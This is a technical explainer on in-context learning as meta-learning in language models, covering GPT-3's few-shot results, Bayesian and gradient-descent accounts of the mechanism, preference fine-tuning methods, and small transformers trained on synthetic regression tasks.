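# Whether pretrained language models already meta-learn, and how preference fine-tuning changes that capacity

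## In-context learning, meta-learning and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, adjusting its numerical weights until it predicts well. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Chat assistants are base models that have had further training, some of which uses judgements about which of two answers is better.

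Base models can also pick up a task from the prompt alone, which is called in-context learning. Information in the prompt improves the model's performance on the task, while its weights stay the same. Researchers disagree over whether this is meta-learning, meaning that pretraining has produced a procedure for learning new tasks, and over how preference training affects it.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with a rule they had made up. They took a common English word, put a random punctuation mark or space between its letters, and asked for the word back. With their own example on the first line, a prompt of this kind might look as follows:

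```
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g!a/r.d e!n = garden
w/i.n!t e/r =
```

GPT-3 restored 8.26% of the garbled words when the prompt held only an instruction (zero-shot), 45.4% with one worked example added (one-shot) and 67.2% with a hundred (few-shot). Without examples, the network computes $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is the garbled word and $y$ is the answer. With $k$ examples, it computes $p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$, and $\theta$ stays the same. The examples change the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates to make a prediction. While the examples are in the prompt, this change makes "winter" more likely after the last equals sign and makes anything else that might follow an equals sign in ordinary text less likely.

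### Outer and inner loops

Meta-learning predates language models. Normally a person picks a learning procedure, such as gradient descent, and a computer applies it to one task. In meta-learning, an outer loop adjusts the weights across many tasks so that an inner loop, the adaptation within a single task, works well. In MAML, a standard method, the inner loop is a few steps of gradient descent, and the outer loop looks for starting weights from which those steps generalise. No one wrote down the inner procedure for in-context learning. According to *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), it exists only implicitly, in the parameters of the trained network.

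Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, give a definition precise enough to use. Take a function that receives a set of examples $D$ and a new input, and returns a prediction. It counts as a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as $D$ grows. Meta-learning is the search for such functions, and for a network $f_\theta$ the outer loop minimises

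$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{j} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1}, x_j),\, y_j\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ penalises a wrong prediction of $y_j$ after the network has seen the $j-1$ earlier examples. Every position in the sequence counts towards the total, so weights that extract something useful from the earlier examples score better than weights that ignore them.

Next-token prediction has much the same form, with documents in place of datasets. At each position, the network incurs a loss on its prediction from everything before it. Unlike the tasks Kirsch and colleagues built, web text was not arranged to train a learner. Brown and colleagues pointed out that ordinary documents sometimes contain repeated sub-tasks, and on that basis they applied the older vocabulary to GPT-3, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. The inner loop takes place within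 the forward pass, the single run of calculation from input to prediction.

Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that they use "meta-learning" only to describe the two-loop structure, leaving open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. They place these possibilities on a spectrum and suggest that GPT-3's position on it varies by task. They reason that translation must come from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using nonsense words seem especially likely to be learned from scratch. On their usage GPT-3 is a meta-learner almost by definition, and the remaining question is what the inner loop does. The outer loop's design does not settle this because, as *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes, the inner procedure can have a different update rule and different inductive biases (built-in leanings towards some solutions over others).

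### How much "it learns" might mean

The weakest claim is that the model predicts better when it has relevant context. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, would count any sequence task where context non-trivially lowers later loss as in-context learning. Formally, the best predictor with access to all earlier observations must beat the best predictor that sees only the current observation and its position. Examples include working out whether "it" refers to a trophy or a suitcase, and storing a pattern and repeating it after a delay. By this standard, every working language model learns in context.

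A stronger claim is that, given a few ambiguous examples, the model behaves roughly like an ideal statistician who knows its training distribution and weighs the candidate tasks accordingly. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports this kind of match in three artificial settings, where some models behaved like the ideal predictor for the particular tasks in their training set, and others like the ideal predictor for the wider distribution those tasks came from. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) applies the idea to sequences in general. It treats each sequence as the product of a hidden task that the model has to infer, which is the core of the Bayesian account of in-context learning. The claim concerns only the model's outputs, so it is compatible with many internal mechanisms.

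The strongest claim is that the network runs an identifiable learning algorithm that also works on unfamiliar tasks. Kirsch and colleagues distinguish this from what they call task identification, in which a model improves over a sequence but only on tasks very similar to those it trained on. To tell the two apart, they measure how much accuracy rises from the first prediction in a sequence to the last, on trained tasks, new tasks and new datasets. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reserves the phrase "true" in-context learning for success on a task outside the pretraining set.

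*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains why success on new tasks seems paradoxical. If a network trains on a fixed list of tasks, it achieves the lowest possible training loss by treating every context as one of those tasks, or as a weighted mixture of them. A network that fits its training tasks perfectly should therefore misinterpret a new one. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that test tasks also cannot be totally unrelated to the pretraining tasks for a model to succeed on them, since no learner does well on everything. An "unfamiliar" task therefore has to mean something like one that is absent from training but shares structure with the training tasks.

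The garbled-word result clearly establishes improvement with examples. It provides little evidence about fit to the training distribution, because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in web text. It is suggestive evidence for the strongest claim. Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 appears to learn the rule at test time, since it rarely succeeds without examples and such strings are unlikely to occur in the training data, though they could not confirm that the strings were absent. But the ingredients of the rule were hardly new to the model, since the answers were all common English words and training on messy web text would reward skipping over stray punctuation. Accuracy figures also cannot identify the algorithm, because two different procedures may give the same answers on every prompt in a test.

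### The dispute over the word "learning"

The blogger nostalgebraist raised objections in *GPT-3* (2020), written immediately after the paper's release. The post separates knowing how to do a task from "knowing we are doing it right now". On this view, pretraining supplies the know-how, and the examples only indicate which of its skills the model should use. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved sums in the prompt for their arithmetic tests, and nostalgebraist asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the forty-ninth. By then, the only hypotheses left to exclude are perverse ones, such as addition in which "52" secretly means "37". On a standard set of language benchmarks, the score rose with the first example and then stayed fairly flat, which is not what one expects of a system that learns as it goes. The blogger was more impressed by a test in which GPT-3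 read the definition of an invented word and used it in a sentence, but complained that the researchers had tried it only about six times.

The argument continued on AI alignment forums, where it became linked to mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a model which itself carries out some form of optimisation. One illustration imagined a model that predicts sun and rain in a world where long wet spells tend to continue. After the model sees several rainy days, its forecasts of rain improve, even though its weights are frozen. It has only learned an accurate conditional probability, but it appears to be learning from the examples. If the patterns themselves drift, so that rain sometimes alternates with sun and sometimes comes in streaks, the model has to adapt to more and more kinds of regularity to predict well. At some point, a good conditional model becomes hard to distinguish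 from a general-purpose learner.

Participants also disagreed about agents that face a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A trained agent with frozen weights tries several machines and settles on the best. Some described this as a learning algorithm that had emerged spontaneously. Others found it unremarkable because any good policy has to use what has happened so far, just as a program that plays Pong has to use the ball's position. Another objection concerned GPT-3, which carries no separate memory from one token to the next. The reply was that it can recompute whatever it needs from the text so far, so the missing memory is little reason for doubt.

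The dispute over terminology reflected a practical worry. A model that merely locates a trained task should stay close to its training data, while one that learns on the fly could do things the data did little to constrain. Much of the disagreement was about where on a continuum to start using a word, and one participant proposed giving up the word for the purposes of the discussion. In a later review of the original post, nostalgebraist still held that the "meta-learning" framing had caused a lot of confusion. The distinction suggests an experiment in which the model is given examples of arithmetic where the plus sign has a non-standard meaning, to see whether the examples still help. Tests of task recognition in pretrained models use variations on this idea.

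### A different phenomenon with a similar name

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, use "implicit meta-learning" for an effect that involves changes to the weights. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Separate training documents stated which alias belonged to whom, and each statement opened with one of two random six-character tags. Statements with one tag agreed with the question-and-answer data, and statements with the other contradicted it.

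In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions and answers to reveal which tag was reliable. The model's answers to questions about these aliases showed that it still absorbed more from statements with the tag that had been reliable before. The earlier training had changed the effect of later weight updates, which is why they compare the result to MAML. The effect was small but held up across 20 runs, and in the Pythia family it became noticeable at about one billion parameters. Oddly, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one.

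None of this depends on examples in the prompt, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues contrast it with in-context learning. In principle, fine-tuning might change how a model responds to the next round of fine-tuning without changing how it responds to few-shot prompts.

### Training after pretraining

Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes the loss as

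$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{(x,y^\star)}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x$ the prompt and $y^\star$ the demonstrated answer. This is still next-token prediction, now on a small and carefully chosen set of texts.

Preference fine-tuning needs comparisons between answers instead of demonstrations. Lambert's example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer says that the Apollo program culminated in a lunar landing in 1969 and that astronauts collected samples. The other says that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts walked around on the moon and came home safely. Both answers are factually correct, so a labeller who prefers the second is choosing its style.

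A reward model turns many such choices into a score. It is a network $r_\phi$ that rates an answer to a prompt, and developers fit it so that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$ with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rocket answer scores 2 and the Apollo answer 1, the model gives the rocket answer a 73% chance of winning. Though the method takes its name from human feedback, Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems.

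In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty applies only to prompts in the training set. If those include no few-shot prompts with invented rules, the formula doesn't directly limit how much the model's behaviour on such prompts can change.

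Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating new answers during training. For any answer $y$, let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how far the answer's log-probability has risen above its value under the reference model. The loss on one preference pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

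Training widens the gap between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops faster.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces judgement with a check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a program passes its tests. It uses the same kind of algorithm as RLHF, but its reward isn't based on anyone's preferences, so its effects need to be measured separately. This is hard to do with released models. For example, according to Lambert, the training of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference examples and roughly 10,000 prompts for RLVR. Comparing its base and final versions measures the combined effect of all three stages.

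These stages have historically used little compute compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The share has since grown, but even a little compute at these stages can change behaviour a great deal. For example, labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

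### Behaviour and capability

That last result measures which answers people preferred, so it doesn't show that the smaller model could do more. Lambert gives a simpler example. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base model named George W. Bush and then rambled on to the governor of Florida. A post-trained model named him, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact, but they differed in how they tended to continue an unfinished sentence.

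A failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. When GPT-3 was given only instructions, it failed to restore more than nine in ten garbled words, but with a hundred examples in the prompt, the same weights succeeded on two thirds of them. Success is more informative, provided the answers were not in the training data. Brown and colleagues checked for this in their three-digit addition test and found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training text.

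The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty on average has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts, although someone still has to pick out the right answer. Lambert also reports that performance on reasoning tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the computation a model uses while answering. "Capability" therefore means what a model can do under a stated method and budget, including how many examples it gets, how many attempts it has, how much text it may write before answering, and whether any further training is allowed. Training needs the tightest limit, because enough of it can teach a model a skill it never had.

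A negative result is still useful if it specifies how the model was tested. GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word, scoring 0.44% even with a hundred examples. The model reads text in tokens that average about 0.7 of a word, so it has to recover the individual letters before it can reorder them. The result shows that GPT-3 lacks the capability under this few-shot prompting. Testing whether it could reverse a word after fine-tuning, or with the letters already spelled out, would take a different experiment.

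## The mathematical case that training on prediction produces a learner

The theoretical reason to expect in-context learning predates GPT-3. Suppose that each training sequence comes from one of many hidden tasks, and that the network sees only the sequence. To predict the later tokens well, it has to infer the task from the earlier ones. Ortega, Wang and colleagues derived the exact form of the best possible predictor for this situation in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). Their result describes an ideal network, so how well it applies to a trained network depends on how closely that network approximates the ideal.

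### The best predictor infers the task

Let $p(z)$ be the probability of drawing task $z$, and let $p(x \mid z)$ be the probability that this task produces the sequence $x$. The network assigns the sequence a probability $q(x)$, which is the product of its next-token probabilities, and incurs a log loss of $-\log q(x)$. Its expected loss is

$$\sum_z p(z)\sum_x p(x\mid z)\big[-\log q(x)\big] \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

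where $p(x)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$ is how often $x$ turns up across all the tasks together. The entropy $H(p)$ measures the randomness of the data, and no network can reduce it. The KL divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The network with the lowest loss therefore reproduces $p$, including its next-token probabilities, which by Bayes' rule are

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_z p(x_t\mid z,x_{<t})\;p(z\mid x_{<t}).$$

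This is the posterior predictive, an average of the next-token predictions under each task, weighted by the task's probability given the context so far. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the network never gets a label for the task. Training pushes it to infer the task only because doing so lowers the loss.

A statistician would have to redo this weighing for every new set of data. In the ideal network, training has already built the procedure into the weights, and Ortega and colleagues call such inference "amortized". This procedure is the inner loop in the two-loop picture of meta-learning.

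### Two coins

Suppose each training sequence records the tosses of one coin. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, and half from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. Two heads in a row have probability 0.64 under the first coin and 0.04 under the other, so after two heads the 0.8 coin has probability $0.64/0.68 = 16/17$. The best forecast for the next toss is

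$$\tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2=\tfrac{13}{17}\approx 0.765.$$

| Tosses so far | Probability of the 0.8 coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| heads, heads, heads | 0.985 | 0.791 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.8 | 0.68 |

Over any number of tosses, the predictor's total loss is at most one bit more than that of a predictor that knew the coin, because the mixture gives any sequence at least half the probability that the true coin gives it. For a task $z$ with prior $p(z)$, the extra loss is at most $-\log_2 p(z)$ bits, or about ten bits if the prior is one in a thousand. Tasks with a low prior can therefore need more context, which is why some theories treat preference fine-tuning as a change of prior.

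Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, which never appeared in training. The predictor's odds in favor of the 0.8 coin are 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails. With a fair coin, this difference tends to wander further from zero as the tosses accumulate, so the predictor usually assigns nearly all its probability to either the 0.8 coin or the 0.2 coin, though neither is the coin being tossed. If a coin lands heads every time, the forecast rises toward 0.8 but cannot exceed it, because the forecast is always an average of 0.8 and 0.2.

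Ortega and colleagues used a coin with a different prior, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the best forecast is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Two heads in a row give 0.75, close to the two-coin answer, but twenty in a row give 0.955, while the two-coin predictor cannot exceed 0.8. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward, on runs of ten tosses. Its memory states formed a lattice much like the one the theory predicts, in which each point represents a count of heads and tails.

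Both predictors are ideal for their own training data. One identifies which of two familiar coins is being flipped, which looks like task recognition. The other estimates a bias it may never have encountered before, which looks like task learning. The same formula covers both, so the theorem can't settle whether in-context learning is "really" learning. The answer depends on which tasks the training data contain and how finely those tasks cover the possibilities.

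### Documents in place of coins

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes the usual assumption that web text can be interpreted as if it were produced by drawing a task and then sampling from it, although nobody assembles it that way. The hidden variables might be anything from a style of writing to the parameters of a regression problem. Ortega and colleagues argued that separate tasks may not be necessary. A network with finitely many memory states, reading one endless stream, must return to some state again and again. The stretches between returns can serve as separate sequences, with the condition of the source at the start of each stretch as its hidden task. They added that designers would have little control over what such a network meta-learns, which they regarded as an open problem in AI safety.

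*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) models each document as having a hidden "concept". The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that steps through unobserved states and emits a token from each. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A network trained on many kinds of document has to infer the concept to continue any of them coherently. The same inference should help it complete a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, each on its own line, and ends with "Marie Curie was".

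The difficulty is that such a prompt is a very odd document. Biographies do not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt has a low probability under every concept, including the right one. Standard theorems about Bayesian convergence typically assume that the data come from the distribution the model describes, and here they don't. Xie and colleagues' proof weighs the evidence within each example against the distortion at its boundaries. Let each example have $k$ tokens, and let $\mathrm{KL}_j(z^*\|z)$ be the average evidence that token $j$ provides for the true concept $z^*$ over a rival $z$. The true concept is distinguishable if, for every rival,

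$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(z^*\|z)\;>\;\epsilon_{\mathrm{start}}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{delim}},$$

where the terms on the right bound the misleading evidence that comes from starting a new example and from the separator between examples. If an example contributes 3 units of log-likelihood in favour of the true concept and its boundary takes away at most 2, the net gain is at least 1 per example. After ten examples, the rival's relative weight has fallen by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most probable answer becomes the best available one. Longer examples help too, even if they only lengthen the input, because the left side grows with $k$ and the right side does not. Where the condition fails, the rival's outputs resemble the true concept's, and under further assumptions the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

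The proof depends on several assumptions about the gap between documents and prompts:

- The separator, such as a line break, comes only from special states and is not much more likely under one concept than another.
- Each example starts roughly as text after a separator would.
- The true concept allows every transition, however rarely. A single impossible transition would give the prompt zero probability and rule the true concept out.
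- The prompt's concept is one of the concepts in pretraining.

The theory also requires the model to fit the pretraining distribution exactly. It is a theory of task recognition because the concept must already be in pretraining.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset with 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens and only five concepts. Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) both learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of examples. Extra examples made no difference to networks pretrained on a single concept. Networks pretrained on random transitions also failed to learn in context, although their data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The networks trained on all five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones, much as the two-coin predictor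 fails on a fair coin. This is unsurprising with so few training concepts, and it is weak evidence about models pretrained on far more.

One of their results fits the theory less well, because the model with the lower pretraining loss was worse at in-context learning. On the version with a 50-token vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and an in-context accuracy of 81%, while an LSTM had a slightly higher loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models. Rearranging the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

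### Two sources of error

The proofs so far assume a perfect fit to the training distribution. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse what happens when pretraining is finite. In their setting a prompt lists inputs and noisy outputs of an unknown function, and the model has to predict the function's value $f$ at a new input. The function belongs to one of a fixed number of families, such as straight lines or a class of curves. Under squared error the best prediction is the posterior mean, $M_{\mathrm{Bayes}}$, which is the average of $f$ over all the functions weighted by their probability given the examples $D$. The error of any model $M$ then splits in two:

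$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-f)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M-M_{\mathrm{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

Suppose the model sees one of the two coins land heads twice and has to estimate that coin's probability of heads. The best estimate, 0.765, still has an expected squared error of 0.020, because it might be the 0.2 coin. A model that answers 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.024, and the additional 0.004 is its Bayes gap.

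More pretraining can shrink the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which shrinks only with more examples in the prompt. Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap that falls as the number of pretraining prompts and their length increase. Part of the bound depends on the number of prompts alone, so in this analysis longer prompts can't fully make up for too few pretraining tasks. The proof covers a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, though a GPT-2-style network showed similar trends in their experiments.

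In Wakayama and Suzuki's analysis of posterior variance, uncertainty about the family of functions falls exponentially with the number of examples, leaving uncertainty about which function within the family is correct. In an experiment that mixed linear and non-linear functions, about three examples were often enough to identify the family. They conclude that benchmarks with few examples mainly test task identification, while longer prompts also test learning within a family. This partly answers nostalgebraist's question about the fiftieth solved sum. Once a model has identified ordinary addition, it has nothing left to estimate, but a fiftieth noisy point on an unknown curve would still help it estimate the curve.

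They also suggest that posterior variance is essentially the only error left in practice, because language models train on so much text. This argument works for prompts that resemble the pretraining data, but it seems not to extend to all prompts, because another of their theorems allows the Bayes gap to grow as the inputs in the prompt move away from those in training.

### Gradient descent in the forward pass

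A rival account describes in-context learning as gradient descent that the network carries out on the examples during its forward pass. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest version, which concerns attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions. Attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at each position. Its output is a sum of the values, each weighted by how well its key matches the current query. Standard transformers pass the weights through a softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left this step out, so the output is $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$.

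Now take $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and fit a linear model $y=Wx$ by gradient descent on half the mean squared error. Starting from $W=0$ with learning rate $\eta$, one step gives

$$W_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad W_1x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

This is the attention formula, with $x_i$ as the key, $y_i$ as the value, the new input $x$ as the query and $\eta/N$ as a constant multiplier. For example, suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and $\eta=0.4$. One gradient step moves the slope from 0 to 2, which gives a prediction of 6. Attention multiplies the new input by each key to get weights of 3 and 6, sums the weighted values to get $2\times3+4\times6=30$, and multiplies by $\eta/N=0.2$, which also gives 6.

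The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, mostly with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer's error rose along with gradient descent's. This is good evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent, since many different methods could have given the same results on the training range.

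The match with gradient descent is looser for more realistic networks. Networks with several layers generally outperformed plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and their behaviour fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Restoring the softmax and other standard components made the agreement worse. The original construction also needs each input and its output to share a token, but text isn't arranged that way. With inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer copied each output next to its input. These results concern small networks on simple regression problems, and von Oswald and colleagues expected them to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Behavioural tests are needed to find out whether large pretrained models do anything similar.

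### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give a result that covers far more networks. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the last token alone, and $A(C,x)$ the output when the context $C$ comes before it. Removing the context and changing the matrix by

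$$\Delta W=\frac{W\,\big[A(C,x)-A(x)\big]\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

leaves the result exactly the same. To check this, multiply $\Delta W$ by $A(x)$. The factor $A(x)^\top A(x)$ cancels the denominator, and what is left is the contribution that the context would have made. With single numbers, if $W=4$ and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 3, the product rises from 8 to 12. Raising $W$ to 6 and leaving the attention output at 2 has the same effect.

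Real transformer blocks also need an adjustment to a bias term. With that adjustment, Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modelled on Google's Gemma, if certain intermediate values are not zero.

The identity holds even for a network with random weights, and for a prompt that contains no task, so it doesn't prove that a prompt fine-tunes the model. The network never computes $\Delta W$. Because $\Delta W$ also changes with the last token, a single fixed update can only approximate the effect of a context. Dherin and colleagues rewrite the token-by-token changes as gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra, since one can write any series of additive changes as gradient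 steps on some linear loss.

Their evidence for learning comes from additional results. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the implicit update equals one step of gradient descent on the regression examples, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates lowered the test loss much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implicit updates did not settle as the context grew. The identity holds for both architectures, so it can't explain why one learns better than the other.

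### How the two accounts fit together

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) again, but suppose that slopes in the training tasks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outputs contain noise with variance 1. The posterior mean of the slope is then

$$\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+1}=\frac{10}{6}\approx1.67.$$

One gradient step from zero gives the same slope if the multiplier $\eta/N$ is $1/6$. The posterior mean is the best answer, and the gradient step is a way of computing it. But the right multiplier depends on the inputs in the prompt, while a layer of linear attention has a single multiplier fixed by its weights, so the layer can compute the posterior mean exactly for some prompts and only approximately for others.

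By Wakayama and Suzuki's identity, a network that minimises squared error also minimises its Bayes gap, as far as its architecture allows, because posterior variance is the same for every model. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites a proof by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma that one gradient step is the optimal in-context learner for one layer of linear attention. The paper's own result, as *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises it, is that the optimal transformer carries out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions. In these cases the gradient step is the closest the layer can get to the Bayesian answer.

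A transformer with more layers can approximate more steps. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes an earlier hypothesis that larger transformers come closer to Bayesian inference for this reason. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the gradient-descent results as "algorithmic realizations of the Bayesian predictor". That is a reasonable reading of the linear cases, but evidence of gradient descent is not automatically evidence of Bayesian inference, or the reverse. A network could compute the posterior mean without gradient descent, or run gradient descent with a step size poorly suited to its training tasks.

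### A finite network trained on web text

The posterior predictive minimises the average loss, and an average gives little weight to rare sequences. Suppose an unusual kind of few-shot prompt makes up one in a billion training sequences. A network's loss could be 100 bits above the optimum on every such prompt, and this would raise its average loss by only a ten-millionth of a bit per sequence. Ortega and colleagues claim a close match only for the most probable sequences, and they list the architecture, the optimiser and the memory capacity among the factors that determine whether training gets near the optimum. GPT-3's garbled-word prompts were probably very rare in its training text, so its success on them depended on how the network generalised, which the theorem does not cover. The same point may help explain how an LSTM could have a slightly worse loss than a transformer and still learn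 much better in context.

Web text also has no agreed list of hidden tasks, and the derivation holds for each of the many ways to split the same distribution into tasks. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that tests on natural language can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorised templates, because the true posterior is unknown. Exact checks need artificial data. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), for instance, specifies the whole training prior and compares a transformer's loss with the computed posterior predictive on the same sequences. It then alters the source to see whether the two still respond alike.

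*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested pretrained models indirectly, using the martingale property, which any exact Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. After two heads, for example, the coin predictor gives the next toss a 0.765 chance of heads. Its forecast for the toss after that will be 0.791 if the next one is heads and 0.68 if it is tails, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is again 0.765. Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is good evidence against exact Bayesian inference on data whose order carries no information. It does not contradict Ortega and colleagues' theorem,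 because order usually matters in ordinary text, so the best predictor of web text may treat the order of a list of examples as informative.

Even a network that reached the optimum would be only as general a learner as its training tasks required. The two coins are a very narrow case. At the other extreme, Ortega and colleagues describe a source that runs random computer programs, with shorter programs more likely. The ideal predictor for that source would eventually pick up any pattern that a program can generate. Web text lies somewhere in between, but we can't work out where from the theorem.

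## Small models trained on known families of tasks

Researchers need a known distribution of tasks to compare a network with the ideal predictor. Web text does not provide one, so they make the training data themselves. They choose a family of tasks, such as linear functions, generate millions of sequences from it, and train a small transformer from scratch to predict the next value. They can then compute the best possible answer to any prompt and compare the network's answer with it. They can also test the network on tasks they know were absent from its training.

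### Linear regression from examples

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used linear functions of 20 variables. Each task is a list of 20 weights, $w$, drawn at random from a normal distribution. An input $x$ is a list of 20 random numbers, and its output is the weighted sum $w^\top x$. A prompt has the form

$$x_1,\; w^\top x_1,\; x_2,\; w^\top x_2,\; \ldots,\; x_k,\; w^\top x_k,\; x_{\text{query}},$$

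and the network has to predict $w^\top x_{\text{query}}$. The prompts contain no words. Each input or output enters the network as a vector, with zeros filling the unused places. The network had the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and it trained for 500,000 steps on 64 new prompts at a time, or 32 million in all.

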